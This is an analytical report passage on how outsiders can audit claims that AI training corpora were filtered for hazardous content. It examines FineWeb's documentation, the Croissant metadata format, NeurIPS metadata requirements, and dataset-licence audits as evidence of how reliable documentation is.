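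Some tests need only the released data. *FineWeb Filtered*, a smaller dataset that a third party made from FineWeb, lists the columns it inherited, which include each document's web address, crawl, date, token count and language score (FastText's confidence in the language it detected). An outsider can use the scores to check that no retained document falls below the cutoff and to see how many only just passed. If many did, a slightly higher cutoff would have removed far more text. With a hazard classifier's scores, an auditor could similarly read the documents just below the removal threshold, where missed hazards are likely to be common. To find what the filter removed by mistake, the auditor has to go back to Common Crawl, because the released scores cover only retained documents.

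Hugging Face describes FineWeb's filtering as removing data that lowers a model's performance. The team chose its filters by training models on differently processed data and comparing them, and it released those models. This is good evidence that the filters improved the data for training, but none of the steps on the card refers to dangerous knowledge. A clearly written protocol for growing a pathogen would probably stay in, because it has no obvious quality defect. FineWeb-Edu might even contain a larger share of such documents than FineWeb, since technical explanations are often educational, though someone would have to measure this. A developer that trained on FineWeb could truthfully call its data "extensively filtered" without having deliberately removed any hazardous material.

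As with the Pile, the name "FineWeb" alone doesn't identify which version of the corpus a model was trained on. An unofficial re-upload of Hugging Face's *FineWeb* card lists the size as more than 18.5 trillion tokens, "originally 15T". If that figure is right, two developers that both trained on "FineWeb" may have used corpora that differ by 3.5 trillion tokens.

The developer of a hazard filter has reason to be less open than the FineWeb team, because published scripts, like a public list of removed documents, would help people find dangerous documents. The developer could still give an auditor the code, scores and input privately, and publish only the card.

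## Croissant metadata

Unlike datasheets and dataset cards, which are written for people, a Croissant file describes a dataset in a form that software can read. Search engines can then find the dataset, and training programs can load it without custom code. *Croissant* (Akhtar et al., 2024) introduced the format at NeurIPS, and MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and universities, maintains it. By MLCommons' count, 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata.

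MLCommons published the current version, 1.1, in January 2026, and claims that its new provenance features enable "chain-of-custody checks and audits". If so, Croissant would suit an audit of hazard filtering much better than a datasheet, because an auditor could check many of the entries with software. Whether the claim holds depends on which entries creators must fill in and how much an auditor can learn from them using software.

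### What a Croissant file contains

A Croissant file is written in JSON-LD, a text format that pairs field names with values and links each name to a published definition. It normally contains none of the dataset's data.

Every Croissant file must give the dataset's name, description, licence, web address, creators and publication date, the version of Croissant it follows, and a list of the dataset's files. A version number for the dataset itself is only recommended. No required field specifically covers processing, so a developer could publish a valid Croissant file for a filtered corpus without mentioning the filter.

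The list of files consists of file objects and file sets. A file object gives one file's location, format, size and hash. A file set describes a group of similar files, such as all the images in an archive, and can include or exclude files by patterns in their names. MLCommons calls these patterns filters, but they are of little use for recording a hazard filter, because a text corpus usually has many documents in each file and a hazard filter removes some of them without changing the file's name.

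Record sets describe what is inside the files. In a text corpus, each record might be one document, with fields for its text, web address and date. Creators can attach annotations to a record set or to a single field. In one of MLCommons' examples, an annotation gives the number of people in a table, 1,450, and links to a Wikidata entry that defines the number as a count. A developer could record the number of retained documents in the same way.

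Annotations can also hold a value for each record, such as a document's score from a hazard classifier. An auditor could then find the borderline documents without rerunning the classifier.

### Hashes and files that change

A file object may include a SHA-256 hash. MLCommons strongly recommends hashes for versioned datasets, so that people can check that they have downloaded the files the creator described. For files that are still changing, it advises creators to leave hashes out, because an outdated hash could make the loading software report an error.

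MLCommons gives the example of a stock price dataset with one file for each year. The creator should provide hashes for past years' files but not for the current year's file, which changes daily. The creator should also keep the same version number when adding new prices, because the structure and meaning of the data stay the same.

Keeping the same version number as new data is added makes sense for stock prices but causes a problem in an audit. Suppose a developer filters a corpus, calls it version 2.0 and then keeps adding web pages. Under this rule, the corpus is still version 2.0, although the filter may never have run on the new pages. An auditor should therefore ask for hashes of the exact files the developer used for training, rather than rely on the version number to identify them.

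Several of the example hashes in the specification are the wrong length. Its fields named "sha256" contain six different values, but only one has the 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash. Three have 32 characters, one has 40, and one is the word "sha256". The 32- and 40-character values may be MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, two older types with those lengths. One archive, Flores 200, has a 64-character value in one example and a 40-character value in another.

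These values are only illustrations, but a creator who followed them might enter an MD5 hash as a SHA-256 hash, and an auditor's comparison would then fail even if the file was unaltered. MD5 is also much weaker evidence than SHA-256, because people know how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

### Provenance

MLCommons recommends recording provenance with PROV-O, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV-O describes the history of data in terms of entities (such as datasets or files), activities (such as web crawls) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). A creator can state that one dataset was derived from another, which activity produced the derived dataset and who was responsible. These statements can apply to a whole dataset, a file, a field or a single value.

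MLCommons lists filtering among the changes that make provenance particularly important, but its examples show that a creator can record a change with little detail. One describes ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately distorted images, as derived from ImageNet through an activity labeled "Corruption Transformation". The entry does not give the type of distortion, the program or its settings. Labels are free text, so a developer could write "Safety filtering" with equally little detail. Software could then identify the filtering step from the metadata, but not what the step removed.

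Developers can also use PROV-O to link an activity to the entities it used, for example by listing the blocklist and the classifier as files with their own hashes. They can add terms from any other vocabulary, including one they have invented, but MLCommons leaves it to whoever reads the file to interpret them. If one developer records a "threshold" and another a "cutoff score", a program written for the first term will not recognise the second. A program can also load both datasets correctly while ignoring both numbers.

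### The responsible AI fields

MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds 20 fields on responsible AI, many of them based on earlier formats such as dataset cards. Nineteen take text, even the one for the number of human labels per item, and the other takes dates.

A dataset creator would most obviously describe a hazard filter in `rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol`, which covers the steps required to get the collected data into a state that a model can process, "e.g. filtering out incomplete entries". Read strictly, this definition excludes hazard filters, because a model can process instructions for growing a pathogen. The creator might therefore use `rai:dataManipulationProtocol`, which MLCommons defines only as a description of the "data manipulation process if applicable".

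MLCommons' example, which concerns satellite images of land burned by wildfires, uses neither field. It describes the manual filtering of cloudy images under `rai:dataCollection` instead. An auditor would have to read at least these three fields before concluding that a creator had not reported a filter.

The same example also puts the number and size of the images in the wrong field, `rai:dataCollectionType`, for which MLCommons recommends values such as "Surveys" or "Web Scraping". A program that checked only whether the field was empty would accept this entry.

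MLCommons published version 1.0 of these fields in March 2024 and left most of the work on traceability to future releases. The PROV-O guidance in Croissant 1.1 covers some of this. In its 2026 rules, NeurIPS also asks for a yes/no field on synthetic data that is not among the original 20. Auditors should check which version of the extension a file declares before deciding that a field is missing or invalid.

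### A filtering step as a Croissant record

Suppose the developer of the billion-document corpus wants to record the filter that removed 2 million documents. A shortened record might look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "example-corpus-filtered",
  "version": "2.0.0",
  "rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol":
    "Removed documents about dangerous biology.",
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "urn:dataset:example-corpus-raw" },
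  "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
    "@type": "prov:Activity",
    "prov:label": "Biology hazard filter",
    "prov:startedAtTime": "2026-03-02T08:00:00Z",
    "prov:endedAtTime": "2026-03-04T17:30:00Z",
    "audit:threshold": 0.5,
    "audit:documentsIn": 1000000000,
    "audit:documentsRemoved": 2000000
  },
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "part-0001.parquet",
    "contentUrl": "data/part-0001.parquet",
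    "sha256": "<64 characters>"
  }],
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "documents",
    "annotation": {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "documents/count",
      "value": 998000000,
      "dataType": "wd:Q4049983"
    }
  }]
}
```

The prefix before each colon shows which vocabulary a term comes from. "cr" is Croissant, "rai" is the responsible AI extension, "prov" is PROV-O and "wd" is Wikidata. "audit" is an invented vocabulary for facts the others do not cover.

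The table shows where each fact would go. "Standard" means that Croissant, its extension or PROV-O has a place for the fact. "Another vocabulary" means that the developer has to borrow or invent a term. "None" means that a dataset description is the wrong place to establish the fact, even though a developer could invent a field for it.

| Audit question | Fact | Status | Where it would go |
|---|---|---|---|
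| Specification | The rule in words | Standard, free text | `rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol` |
| Specification | Blocklist and classifier | Standard | Entities linked to the PROV-O activity |
| Specification | Threshold, unit of removal | Another vocabulary | `audit:threshold` and similar terms |
| Scope | Source datasets | Standard | `prov:wasDerivedFrom` |
| Scope | Training stage that used the filtered data | Another vocabulary | An invented term |
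| Execution | Start and end times | Standard | The PROV-O activity |
| Execution | Documents retained | Standard | An annotation on the record set |
| Execution | Documents examined and removed | Another vocabulary | `audit:documentsIn`, `audit:documentsRemoved` |
| Effect | Recall, precision, sample sizes | Another vocabulary | An invented term, or prose in `rai:dataLimitations` |
| Link | Hashes of the retained files | Standard, optional | `sha256` |
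| Link | Proof that the training job read these files | None | The training system's logs |
| All five | Whether an outsider has tested the entries | None | The auditor's report |

The numbers in this record are consistent, because 1 billion minus 2 million is 998 million. An auditor's software could check this sum for thousands of files if it recognised the invented terms. But the same record would fit both Filter A and the much weaker Filter B, so the developer would also have to add an estimate of recall and explain the method used.

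### Testing the chain-of-custody claim

Croissant has an equivalent of the chain of custody used in court cases, which MLCommons describes as "a detailed audit trail embedded in the metadata". Auditors can follow it from a dataset back to its sources. In court, a chain of custody records who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it, which helps a judge decide whether anyone could have tampered with it.

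The record in the example identifies the raw corpus as `urn:dataset:example-corpus-raw`, a name without a version or a hash. MLCommons' ImageNet-C example identifies its source in the same way. An auditor could not tell from such an identifier whether the developer had changed the raw corpus after running the filter. The developer could fix this by giving the raw corpus its own Croissant file, with a hash for every data file.

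The retained files are easier to check. The auditor can compute their hashes and compare them with those in the record, which would reveal any change to the files since the developer recorded the hashes. But matching hashes do not show that the files came out of the filter. A developer who hashed an unfiltered copy by mistake would produce a record that passed this test.

The activity is the hardest part to verify. Its label, times and counts are statements by the developer, and Croissant has no built-in digital signature that would reveal later edits. Someone who changed "documentsRemoved" from 1.2 million to 2 million would leave no trace in the file. To detect such a change, an auditor would need the filter's logs or a copy of the record that a third party had kept since the filtering.

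MLCommons' claim is therefore true only in a limited sense. Croissant 1.1 gives developers a standard way to record a chain of custody, and software can follow whatever they record. A record with hashes, settings and counts would be better evidence than a plain description, but a Croissant file is valid without any of these entries.

MLCommons names Common Crawl as an early adopter of Croissant 1.1. This could help auditors of text corpora, since FineWeb and many others start from Common Crawl's pages. Each corpus's records would still have to link to the particular crawls it used.

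### The NeurIPS requirement

NeurIPS already required a Croissant file with every dataset submission. For 2026, the chairs of its Evaluations and Datasets track made the responsible AI metadata compulsory too. Reviewers will see a flag on submissions without this metadata, according to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026).

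The minimum set has eight entries. Six cover limitations, biases, sensitive information, intended uses, social impact and whether any of the data is synthetic. The other two come from PROV-O and cover the source datasets and the activities that produced the new one. NeurIPS tells authors to describe any "cleaning, or filtering steps" under the activities so that the work is reproducible. This is a higher standard than a datasheet's request for a description, because a statement such as "we removed harmful content" doesn't give enough detail to reproduce the filter.

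Authors can leave some details out of the Croissant file. They can point to a section of their paper if the information does not fit, and the required entries for each data file do not include a hash. The place to document filtering also seems to have changed. What appears to be an earlier version of the NeurIPS guidelines listed the extension's preprocessing field, to be filled in "where relevant", so an auditor comparing datasets from different years may have to check both places.

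NeurIPS provides an online checker for authors to use before they submit. A public copy, *Croissant Validator for NeurIPS*, lists four checks:

- The file is valid JSON.
- It follows the Croissant schema.
- All the required responsible AI fields are present.
- Software can generate records from the data within a reasonable time.

The code for *Croissant JSON-LD Validator for NeurIPS*, apparently the 2025 version, has no check for the responsible AI fields. It runs the other three checks in order and stops at the first failure.

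All four checks are useful, but none tests whether a description of a filter is true or even informative. An author who wrote "standard filtering" under the activities would probably pass. The guidelines do not clearly make reviewers responsible for testing this either, since they state only that reviewers will check for the "presence" of the information.

The checker also probably would not reliably catch hashes like those in the specification's examples. The specification defines the hash as text, so a 32-character value has the right data type, and the published list of checks does not include hash length. The last check could expose a wrong hash if the software compares it with the file while loading the data, but only for the files it loads. NeurIPS acknowledges that some datasets cannot be loaded automatically.

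The requirement covers only datasets that researchers submit to one NeurIPS track. Researchers must make these datasets public if NeurIPS accepts them, so the requirement does not apply to a commercial developer's private corpus. It could still influence such developers indirectly, because the researchers and tools that produce these records for the conference could also produce them for an internal corpus.

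### How consistently people read descriptions of preprocessing

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models could fill in Croissant fields by reading the papers that introduce datasets. It also gives an idea of how often and how clearly such papers describe preprocessing.

The researchers collected 602 papers, mostly on popular Hugging Face datasets, and had a language model fill in 30 fields for each one. For 102 of the papers, at least three human annotators compared each value with the text and rated it correct, partially correct or not correct. A majority vote settled 95% of the cases, and the researchers resolved the rest.

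The preprocessing field had an entry for 94% of these 102 papers. An entry means only that the paper described some kind of cleaning or formatting, such as resizing images, so the high rate is less encouraging for auditors than it looks. The entries also came from the papers, so the figure does not measure how often dataset creators fill in the field themselves.

The annotators often disagreed about whether the preprocessing entries were right. Arda and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

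AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With three possible ratings, chance agreement is half the sum of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of all ratings that fall in each category. Suppose that annotators rate 80% of the entries correct, 15% partially correct and 5% not correct:

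chance agreement = ½ × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The researchers reported AC1 alongside Krippendorff's alpha, a more common measure that can be misleadingly low when most ratings are the same. In this example, the chance agreement used to calculate alpha would be about 0.67. If two annotators gave the same rating 90% of the time, alpha would be about 0.70 and AC1 about 0.88.

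The preprocessing field's AC1 was 0.46, one of the lowest scores in the study. With the shares in the example, two annotators would have given the same rating only about 55% of the time. The annotators had the same paper and proposed entry in front of them, and most had experience with machine-learning datasets. An auditor who reads a free-text account of a hazard filter should therefore expect a colleague to understand it differently.

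Arda and colleagues conclude that people disagree mainly about fields that require interpretation. Agreement was 0.96 on the yes/no question of whether a dataset is live. Missing information does not explain the disagreement. Only 4% of the papers described how gaps in the data were filled, but agreement on that field was 0.93 because annotators could easily see that the information was absent.

Short, structured fields can be ambiguous too. The lowest score in the study, −0.09, was for the name of the dataset's publisher. Some annotators took this to mean the hosting site, and others the conference or the authors' institution. A field called "documents removed" could cause the same confusion unless its definition specified whether to count duplicates and documents removed by other filters.

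Auditors also have reason to check whether a person or a model wrote an entry. The study's best model scored 0.709 out of 1 across all fields and 0.79 on preprocessing, where a partly correct answer earned half a point. When a paper left out information, models tended to write an answer anyway. A generated Croissant file could therefore describe a filter that the dataset's creators never reported. Arda and colleagues recommend that authors explicitly approve entries in fields with low agreement before publication.

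A weakness of the study is that its annotators started from a model's answers, which may have influenced their judgement. When the researchers repeated the annotation on ten papers with a different model's answers, the overall ranking of the systems stayed similar, but each model scored much better against the records that had started from its own answers.

### Generating records from the files

Hosting sites can fill in Croissant's structural fields only after someone uploads the data. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, released in May 2026, that fills in these fields on the data owner's computer. The program is intended for data that owners are not allowed to upload, such as hospital records, but a developer could also use it for an internal pretraining corpus.

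Croissant Baker searches a folder for data files and computes the size and SHA-256 hash of each one. It uses a separate module for each file format to find the file's structure, such as the columns and number of rows in a table. It then writes the Croissant file and validates it. When Al Attrach and colleagues compared the results with existing metadata from several fields, the two agreed in 97–100% of cases. One test dataset had 886 million rows, nearly as many as the documents in the billion-document example, though a real corpus would have much more text in each row.

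In a comparison on seven public datasets, the program Croissant Baker recorded a hash for every file, whereas Hugging Face and Kaggle provided placeholder links or a single hash for a whole archive. An auditor should therefore not assume that an automatically generated Croissant file contains usable hashes.

The program cannot work out a dataset's filtering history in the same way. If the retained files contain 998 million documents, it can count them, but the count does not show that there were 1 billion before filtering. Different filtering rules can also produce the same retained set. Croissant Baker includes responsible AI metadata only when the user supplies it.

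A developer could recover part of the history by running the program on the corpus before and after filtering. The difference between the two counts would be the number of documents removed, and the two sets of hashes would identify the exact input and output. This would be better evidence than a number typed into a form, because an auditor with access to both copies could repeat the calculation. The two runs would not reveal the filtering rule or threshold, which the filtering program would have to record as it ran.

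Hashes would also catch changes that structural checks miss. Al Attrach and colleagues removed a file, renamed another and changed a column's name, and validation detected all three. If someone put hazardous documents back into an existing file, its name and columns would stay the same, but its hash would change.

Croissant Baker keeps the values it computes from the files separate from those that a person or another program supplies. An auditor can verify the computed values by running the program again. Any description of a hazard filter is a supplied value, so the auditor needs the filter's code and logs to check it.

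## The Data Provenance Initiative's audits of dataset licences

A dataset's licence states what other people may do with the data. Somebody has to supply this information, as with the description of a hazard filter. But licences are usually short and public, and most belong to a few standard types, so outsiders can check them much more easily than they can check a filter. Researchers have checked the licences of thousands of datasets, which gives auditors some idea of how far to trust supplied information.

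Much of this work comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer project of legal and machine-learning experts. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets and compared them with the licences shown on three websites. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the paper as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

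### How the auditors traced a licence

The datasets were for fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further, for example to follow instructions. Experts chose widely used collections such as Alpaca, OpenAssistant and the Flan Collection. The preprint's text gives the number of collections as 44, but the 38 listed in its table contain all 1,858 datasets.

Five of the collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, or 92%. The team also kept duplicates where collections overlapped. The results are therefore not independent, and one person's mistake about a large collection could have added hundreds of errors to the total.

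Legal experts annotated the datasets by hand, with help from GPT-4 on some fields. For each licence, the annotator followed four main steps:

1. Gather every licence reported for the dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code (a site that linked papers to their code and data) and other pages.
2. Look for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data, as opposed to the accompanying code. A Hugging Face label counted only if the creators had uploaded it themselves.
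3. Record the type of licence, or "Unspecified" if there was none for the data.
4. Classify its conditions, including whether it allows commercial use. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest condition applied.

The researchers then sorted their results and the websites' labels into four categories: commercial, unspecified, non-commercial and academic-only. A website's label counted as correct if it was in the right category, even if it named the wrong licence. For example, confusing the MIT and Apache licences would not have been an error, because both allow commercial use.

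"Correct" here means that a label matches what the dataset's creators reported. Longpre and colleagues did not establish whether the creators had the right to grant the licence. The audit can therefore show that information was lost or changed between the creators' report and a website, but not that the report was true.

### What the headline rates count

According to the abstracts of both versions, hosting sites omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases and had error rates of more than 50%. These figures overlap, because a missing label also counts as an error if the auditors found a licence elsewhere. Readers can separate them using the counts in the preprint.

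| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets compared | 1,858 | 1,858 | 1,858 |
| No licence shown | 1,339 (72%) | 1,289 (69%) | 1,299 (70%) |
| Site and auditors disagree, including omissions | 1,051 (57%) | 1,203 (65%) | 857 (46%) |
| Licence shown | 519 | 569 | 559 |
| Licence shown, auditors disagree | 170 (33%) | 309 (54%) | 81 (14%) |
| – auditors found no licence for the data | 112 | 175 | 47 |
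| – site more permissive than the creators | 58 | 124 | 9 |
| – site stricter than the creators | 0 | 10 | 25 |

The omission rate includes the 570 datasets, out of 1,858, for which the auditors found no licence. Excluding them gives a better measure of omission. Among the remaining 1,288, GitHub omitted the licence for 68%, Hugging Face for 69% and Papers with Code for 60%.

In the audits, a blank licence field usually did not mean that the dataset had no licence. When a site showed no licence, the auditors found none elsewhere in 31% to 40% of cases. In the rest, the creators had chosen a licence that the site did not display.

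Omitted licences accounted for 84% of the errors on GitHub, 74% on Hugging Face and 91% on Papers with Code. When a site did show a licence, the auditors disagreed with it in 14% to 54% of cases, depending on the site. Even these rates overstate how many labels were false. For 112 datasets on GitHub, for instance, the auditors could not trace the label to a licence for the data, so the label was unsupported, but the creators might still have agreed with it.

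Labels directly contradicted the creators' licence in 58 cases on GitHub (14%), 134 on Hugging Face (34%) and 34 on Papers with Code (7%). The percentages are shares of the datasets for which both the site and the auditors had a licence.

### Whether the errors leaned towards permissiveness

Longpre and colleagues report that GitHub's labels were too permissive in 29% of cases, Hugging Face's in 27% and Papers with Code's in 16%. The counts yield these percentages only if a missing label is treated as more permissive than a non-commercial licence, and a commercial label as more permissive than no licence. Missing labels make up 374 of the 544 cases classed as too permissive on GitHub and 256 of the 296 on Papers with Code.

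Among the direct contradictions alone, the direction of the errors varies by site. All 58 on GitHub were too permissive, as were 124 of the 134 on Hugging Face, but 25 of the 34 on Papers with Code were too strict. GitHub had no dataset in either of the restrictive categories, so its errors could hardly have been too strict. Hugging Face therefore provides the clearest evidence that errors tend to be too permissive.

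The researchers think this happened because contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. The researchers' own classification may also have contributed, because they treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms made up 12.3% of the licences they recorded, and they acknowledge that it is disputed whether the terms bind people who did not generate the data.

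### Differences between the versions

The published figures differ slightly, but not enough to change the findings. The preprint's text gives the share of Hugging Face licences in a different category as 66%, while its table gives 1,203 of 1,858, or 65%. MIT Media Lab's project page, *Data Provenance for AI*, lists an omission rate of "68%+" and "over 45" collections, which may come from another draft. The table is the best source because readers can recalculate its percentages. It supports an omission rate of 69–72% and a mismatch rate of 46–65%, depending on the site. The abstracts' "more than 70%" for omissions is therefore rounded, and their "more than 50%" for mismatches does not hold for Papers with Code.

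### Restrictions from a dataset's sources

A dataset's creators may report their own licence correctly but leave out restrictions on the material they used. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in 3,916 datasets (3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video). They traced each dataset to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of repositories, websites and papers, and recorded the sources' terms as well as the dataset's licence.

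| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content with a non-commercial licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

The last two rows measure content in tokens for text and in hours for speech and video. The restrictions on text often came from OpenAI or another company whose model had generated some of the data, while those on speech and video often came from websites and social media. The paper's summary gives the share of restricted content as over 80% for every type of data, although the detailed figure for speech is 78%.

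A dataset's licence can be accurate even if one of its sources is restricted. The researchers leave open how far developers must follow the source's terms, which may depend on the country and the use. But the difference between the licence and those terms shows how little an auditor can learn from a dataset's own label about what went into it. A filtering claim has the same weakness if a developer describes its own filter accurately but does not know what its suppliers removed or added.

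### Tracing dependencies by machine

Tracing thousands of datasets by hand takes a long time, so Kim, Sohn and colleagues built an AI agent to do it (*Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, 2025). The agent searches the web for a dataset's licence terms and its dependencies, meaning the datasets, models, software and other material its creators used. It then repeats the search for each dependency until it finds no more.

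The agent scores every item on 18 legal criteria, such as whether the terms allow modification. A dataset's overall score on each criterion is the lowest score given to it or any of its dependencies. A dataset whose own licence allows commercial use therefore gets a worse overall rating than it would alone if one of its sources contains personal information and has a non-commercial licence.

Kim and colleagues started from 3,612 datasets: the 3,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face in September 2024, and 612 that the Data Provenance Initiative's collection depended on. Tracing their dependencies led to 17,429 items in all, and the longest chain of dependencies had 16 steps. Of 2,852 datasets whose own terms allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) still qualified once the agent had taken their dependencies into account.

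To test the agent, the researchers used 216 popular datasets for which five legal experts had jointly agreed on the right answers. They measured accuracy as the overlap between two lists:

accuracy = items on both lists / items on either list

The agent scored 81% on dependencies and 96% on licence terms. Lawyers working individually scored 64% and 88%. A lawyer took about 40 minutes per dataset and cost $207, compared with 53 seconds and $0.29 for the agent.

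The agent found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items, mostly because the information was not online, and the scoring system gives unclear permission a lower class than clear permission. A dataset could therefore lose its commercial status because a source had no known licence, as well as because a source forbade commercial use, so the results do not mean that 2,247 licences were wrong. Under the lowest-score rule, a dependency listed by mistake can lower a dataset's rating but not raise it, and a missed dependency can hide a problem.

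Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread along the chain and that their system does not account for how certain each piece of information is. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, which describes the resulting database, adds that lawyers check the findings but the company cannot guarantee their accuracy.

### How conditions get lost

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) suggests how licence labels become separated from the facts behind them. Permissive licences require people who redistribute material to include the full licence text and certain notices. The paper found both in only 2.3% of Hugging Face datasets, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. Software developers usually put the licence in its own file, while Hugging Face treats it mainly as a label. The paper considers the gap consistent with the idea that a site's design affects what its users supply,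 though the two groups of users may differ in other ways.

*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from datasets to models and then to applications. Permissive licences carried through to the application 95.1% of the time, but every category of licence that imposed obligations did so less than 7% of the time. Part of this difference may arise because developers choose permissive licences for their applications by default, whatever the data's licence.

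Qualifications to a filtering claim could disappear in the same way. A corpus's creators might write that they filtered its web pages for dangerous biology but not its scientific papers. If a later developer shortens this to "filtered for dangerous biology", the claim appears to cover the papers too.

### What the Initiative recorded about filtering

The Initiative's audit records each dataset's identifiers, languages, tasks, topics, text lengths, format, date, licences, text sources, creators and number of downloads. It has no field for filtering. The "filter" on the project's website only selects datasets by properties such as licence.

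The Data Provenance Initiative's researchers kept overlapping datasets partly because the same data might have been filtered differently in different collections, but they did not record those differences.

Two of the fields could still help an auditor a little. The list of text sources shows which kinds of material a filter should have covered. The list of topics might show that a dataset contains biology, but GPT-4 produced that list from a sample of 100 examples per dataset, which is far too few to find rare hazardous material.

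### From licences to filters

These findings suggest that filtering records are probably unreliable too, because licences are easier to record correctly. A creator can copy a licence's name from a menu, anyone can look up the original, and a mistake can have legal consequences, yet websites lacked most of the licences that the auditors found. An accurate filtering record needs a definition, a threshold, a list of sources and several counts, and outsiders can rarely check it against anything.

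Some of the causes of wrong or missing licences would also affect filtering documentation. People can mistake one dataset version's filter for another's, just as they can mistake a code licence for a data licence, and a re-upload can lose a description of filtering as easily as a licence.

However, many of the errors came from people who had uploaded or catalogued somebody else's data. A developer that describes its own hazard filter has the code and logs, or at least employs someone who does. The audits compared the licences listed on copies with those the creators stated, so they do not measure how often creators are wrong about their own work. BookCorpus is better evidence of that, because hundreds of its files fell short of the minimum length its creators reported, but it is a single dataset.

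The datasets also differ in who made them. The Initiative's first audit covered fine-tuning datasets, and academic organisations had helped to create 69% of them. Many of these creators probably had no lawyer to consult. A company that trains a large model has specialist staff, and its engineers may understand a filter much better than a graduate student understands copyright. But the company may want to make its filter sound effective, and few outsiders can contradict it.

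The main objection is that no one seems to have measured a comparable error rate for filtering fields. That rate could be higher or lower than the rate for licences, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of all filtering claims are false.

The audits do support the narrower conclusion that auditors should not rely on a description of filtering found on a hosting site or in a later developer's documents until they have traced it to whoever ran the filter. This also applies when commercial developers build on public corpora, because they then depend on other people's descriptions. If a developer documents only its own filter, the licence audits justify checking the record but give little indication of what the check will find.

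### A comparable audit of filtering fields

Researchers could measure the error rate directly, starting with public corpora and other people's copies and derivatives of them. For each copy or derivative, one annotator would collect every statement about filtering from its card, its Croissant file and any paper about it. A second annotator, without seeing those statements, would determine what the original creators reported and what their published code did. The possible outcomes closely match those in the licence audit.

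| Outcome for a licence | Outcome for a filter |
|---|---|
| The site omits a licence that the creators gave | The copy's documentation omits a filter that the creators reported |
| The site shows a licence that nobody can trace | The documentation claims a filter that nobody can trace |
| The site's label is more permissive | The documentation claims a broader or stricter filter than the creators ran |
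| The site's label is stricter | The documentation claims a narrower or weaker filter than the creators ran |

The auditors would need to report omissions and contradictions separately, each with its own denominator. They would also need fixed definitions for each field, because annotators in the *CroissantMiner* study often disagreed about free-text descriptions of preprocessing. A specific claim such as "the filter covers all sources" is easier to judge consistently than "the description is accurate".

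To estimate an error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the audit would need about 385 datasets if the true rate were 50%, which is the hardest case:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 385

This assumes that the datasets are independent. If the auditors took ten from each collection, and the errors within a collection had a correlation of 0.5, they would need 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5 times as many datasets, or about 2,100 instead of 385. Taking one dataset from each collection would avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues report that a lawyer's work on one dataset costs $207. At that rate, two annotators for each of 385 datasets would cost about $160,000. Engineers might charge less than lawyers, but tracing a filter would probably take longer than tracing a licence.

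The design so far would compare documents only with other documents and with code. For a smaller number of corpora, the auditors could also test the data itself, as outsiders can with FineWeb. This second stage would measure how often creators misdescribe their own data, which the licence audits could not do.

Public corpora with hazard filters may be too rare for a sample of 385, so most of the audit would have to cover language, quality and other ordinary filters. Its results would describe only corpora whose makers chose to publish them. Auditors would need access to commercial developers' records and data to find the rate for their internal corpora.

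## C4 and LAION-5B: two documented filters checked by outsiders

Outside researchers compared filter descriptions with the actual data for two large public corpora, C4 in 2021 and LAION-5B in 2023. C4 is a collection of web text, and LAION-5B is a collection of links to captioned images. C4's creators wanted to remove offensive language, and LAION-5B's wanted to remove illegal images. Neither filter targeted dangerous knowledge, but like a hazard filter, both had to find unwanted material in far more data than anyone could check by hand.

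### C4's published rule

Researchers at Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, to train the language model T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how they took Common Crawl's text from April 2019 and cleaned it with a short list of rules. For example, they dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages with a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code.

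To deal with offensive language, C4's developers removed every page that contained any word on a public list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". They linked to the list and released their code, which makes the rule very clear to an auditor. However, their description omits how many pages the rule removed and what those pages were about.

### Rebuilding the corpus

Anyone could recreate C4 with the released scripts, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published three versions of the corpus so that others could study the filters without paying for the computing.

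| Version | Filters applied | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.EN.NOCLEAN | English language only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST | All except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4.EN | All | 365 million | 156 billion |

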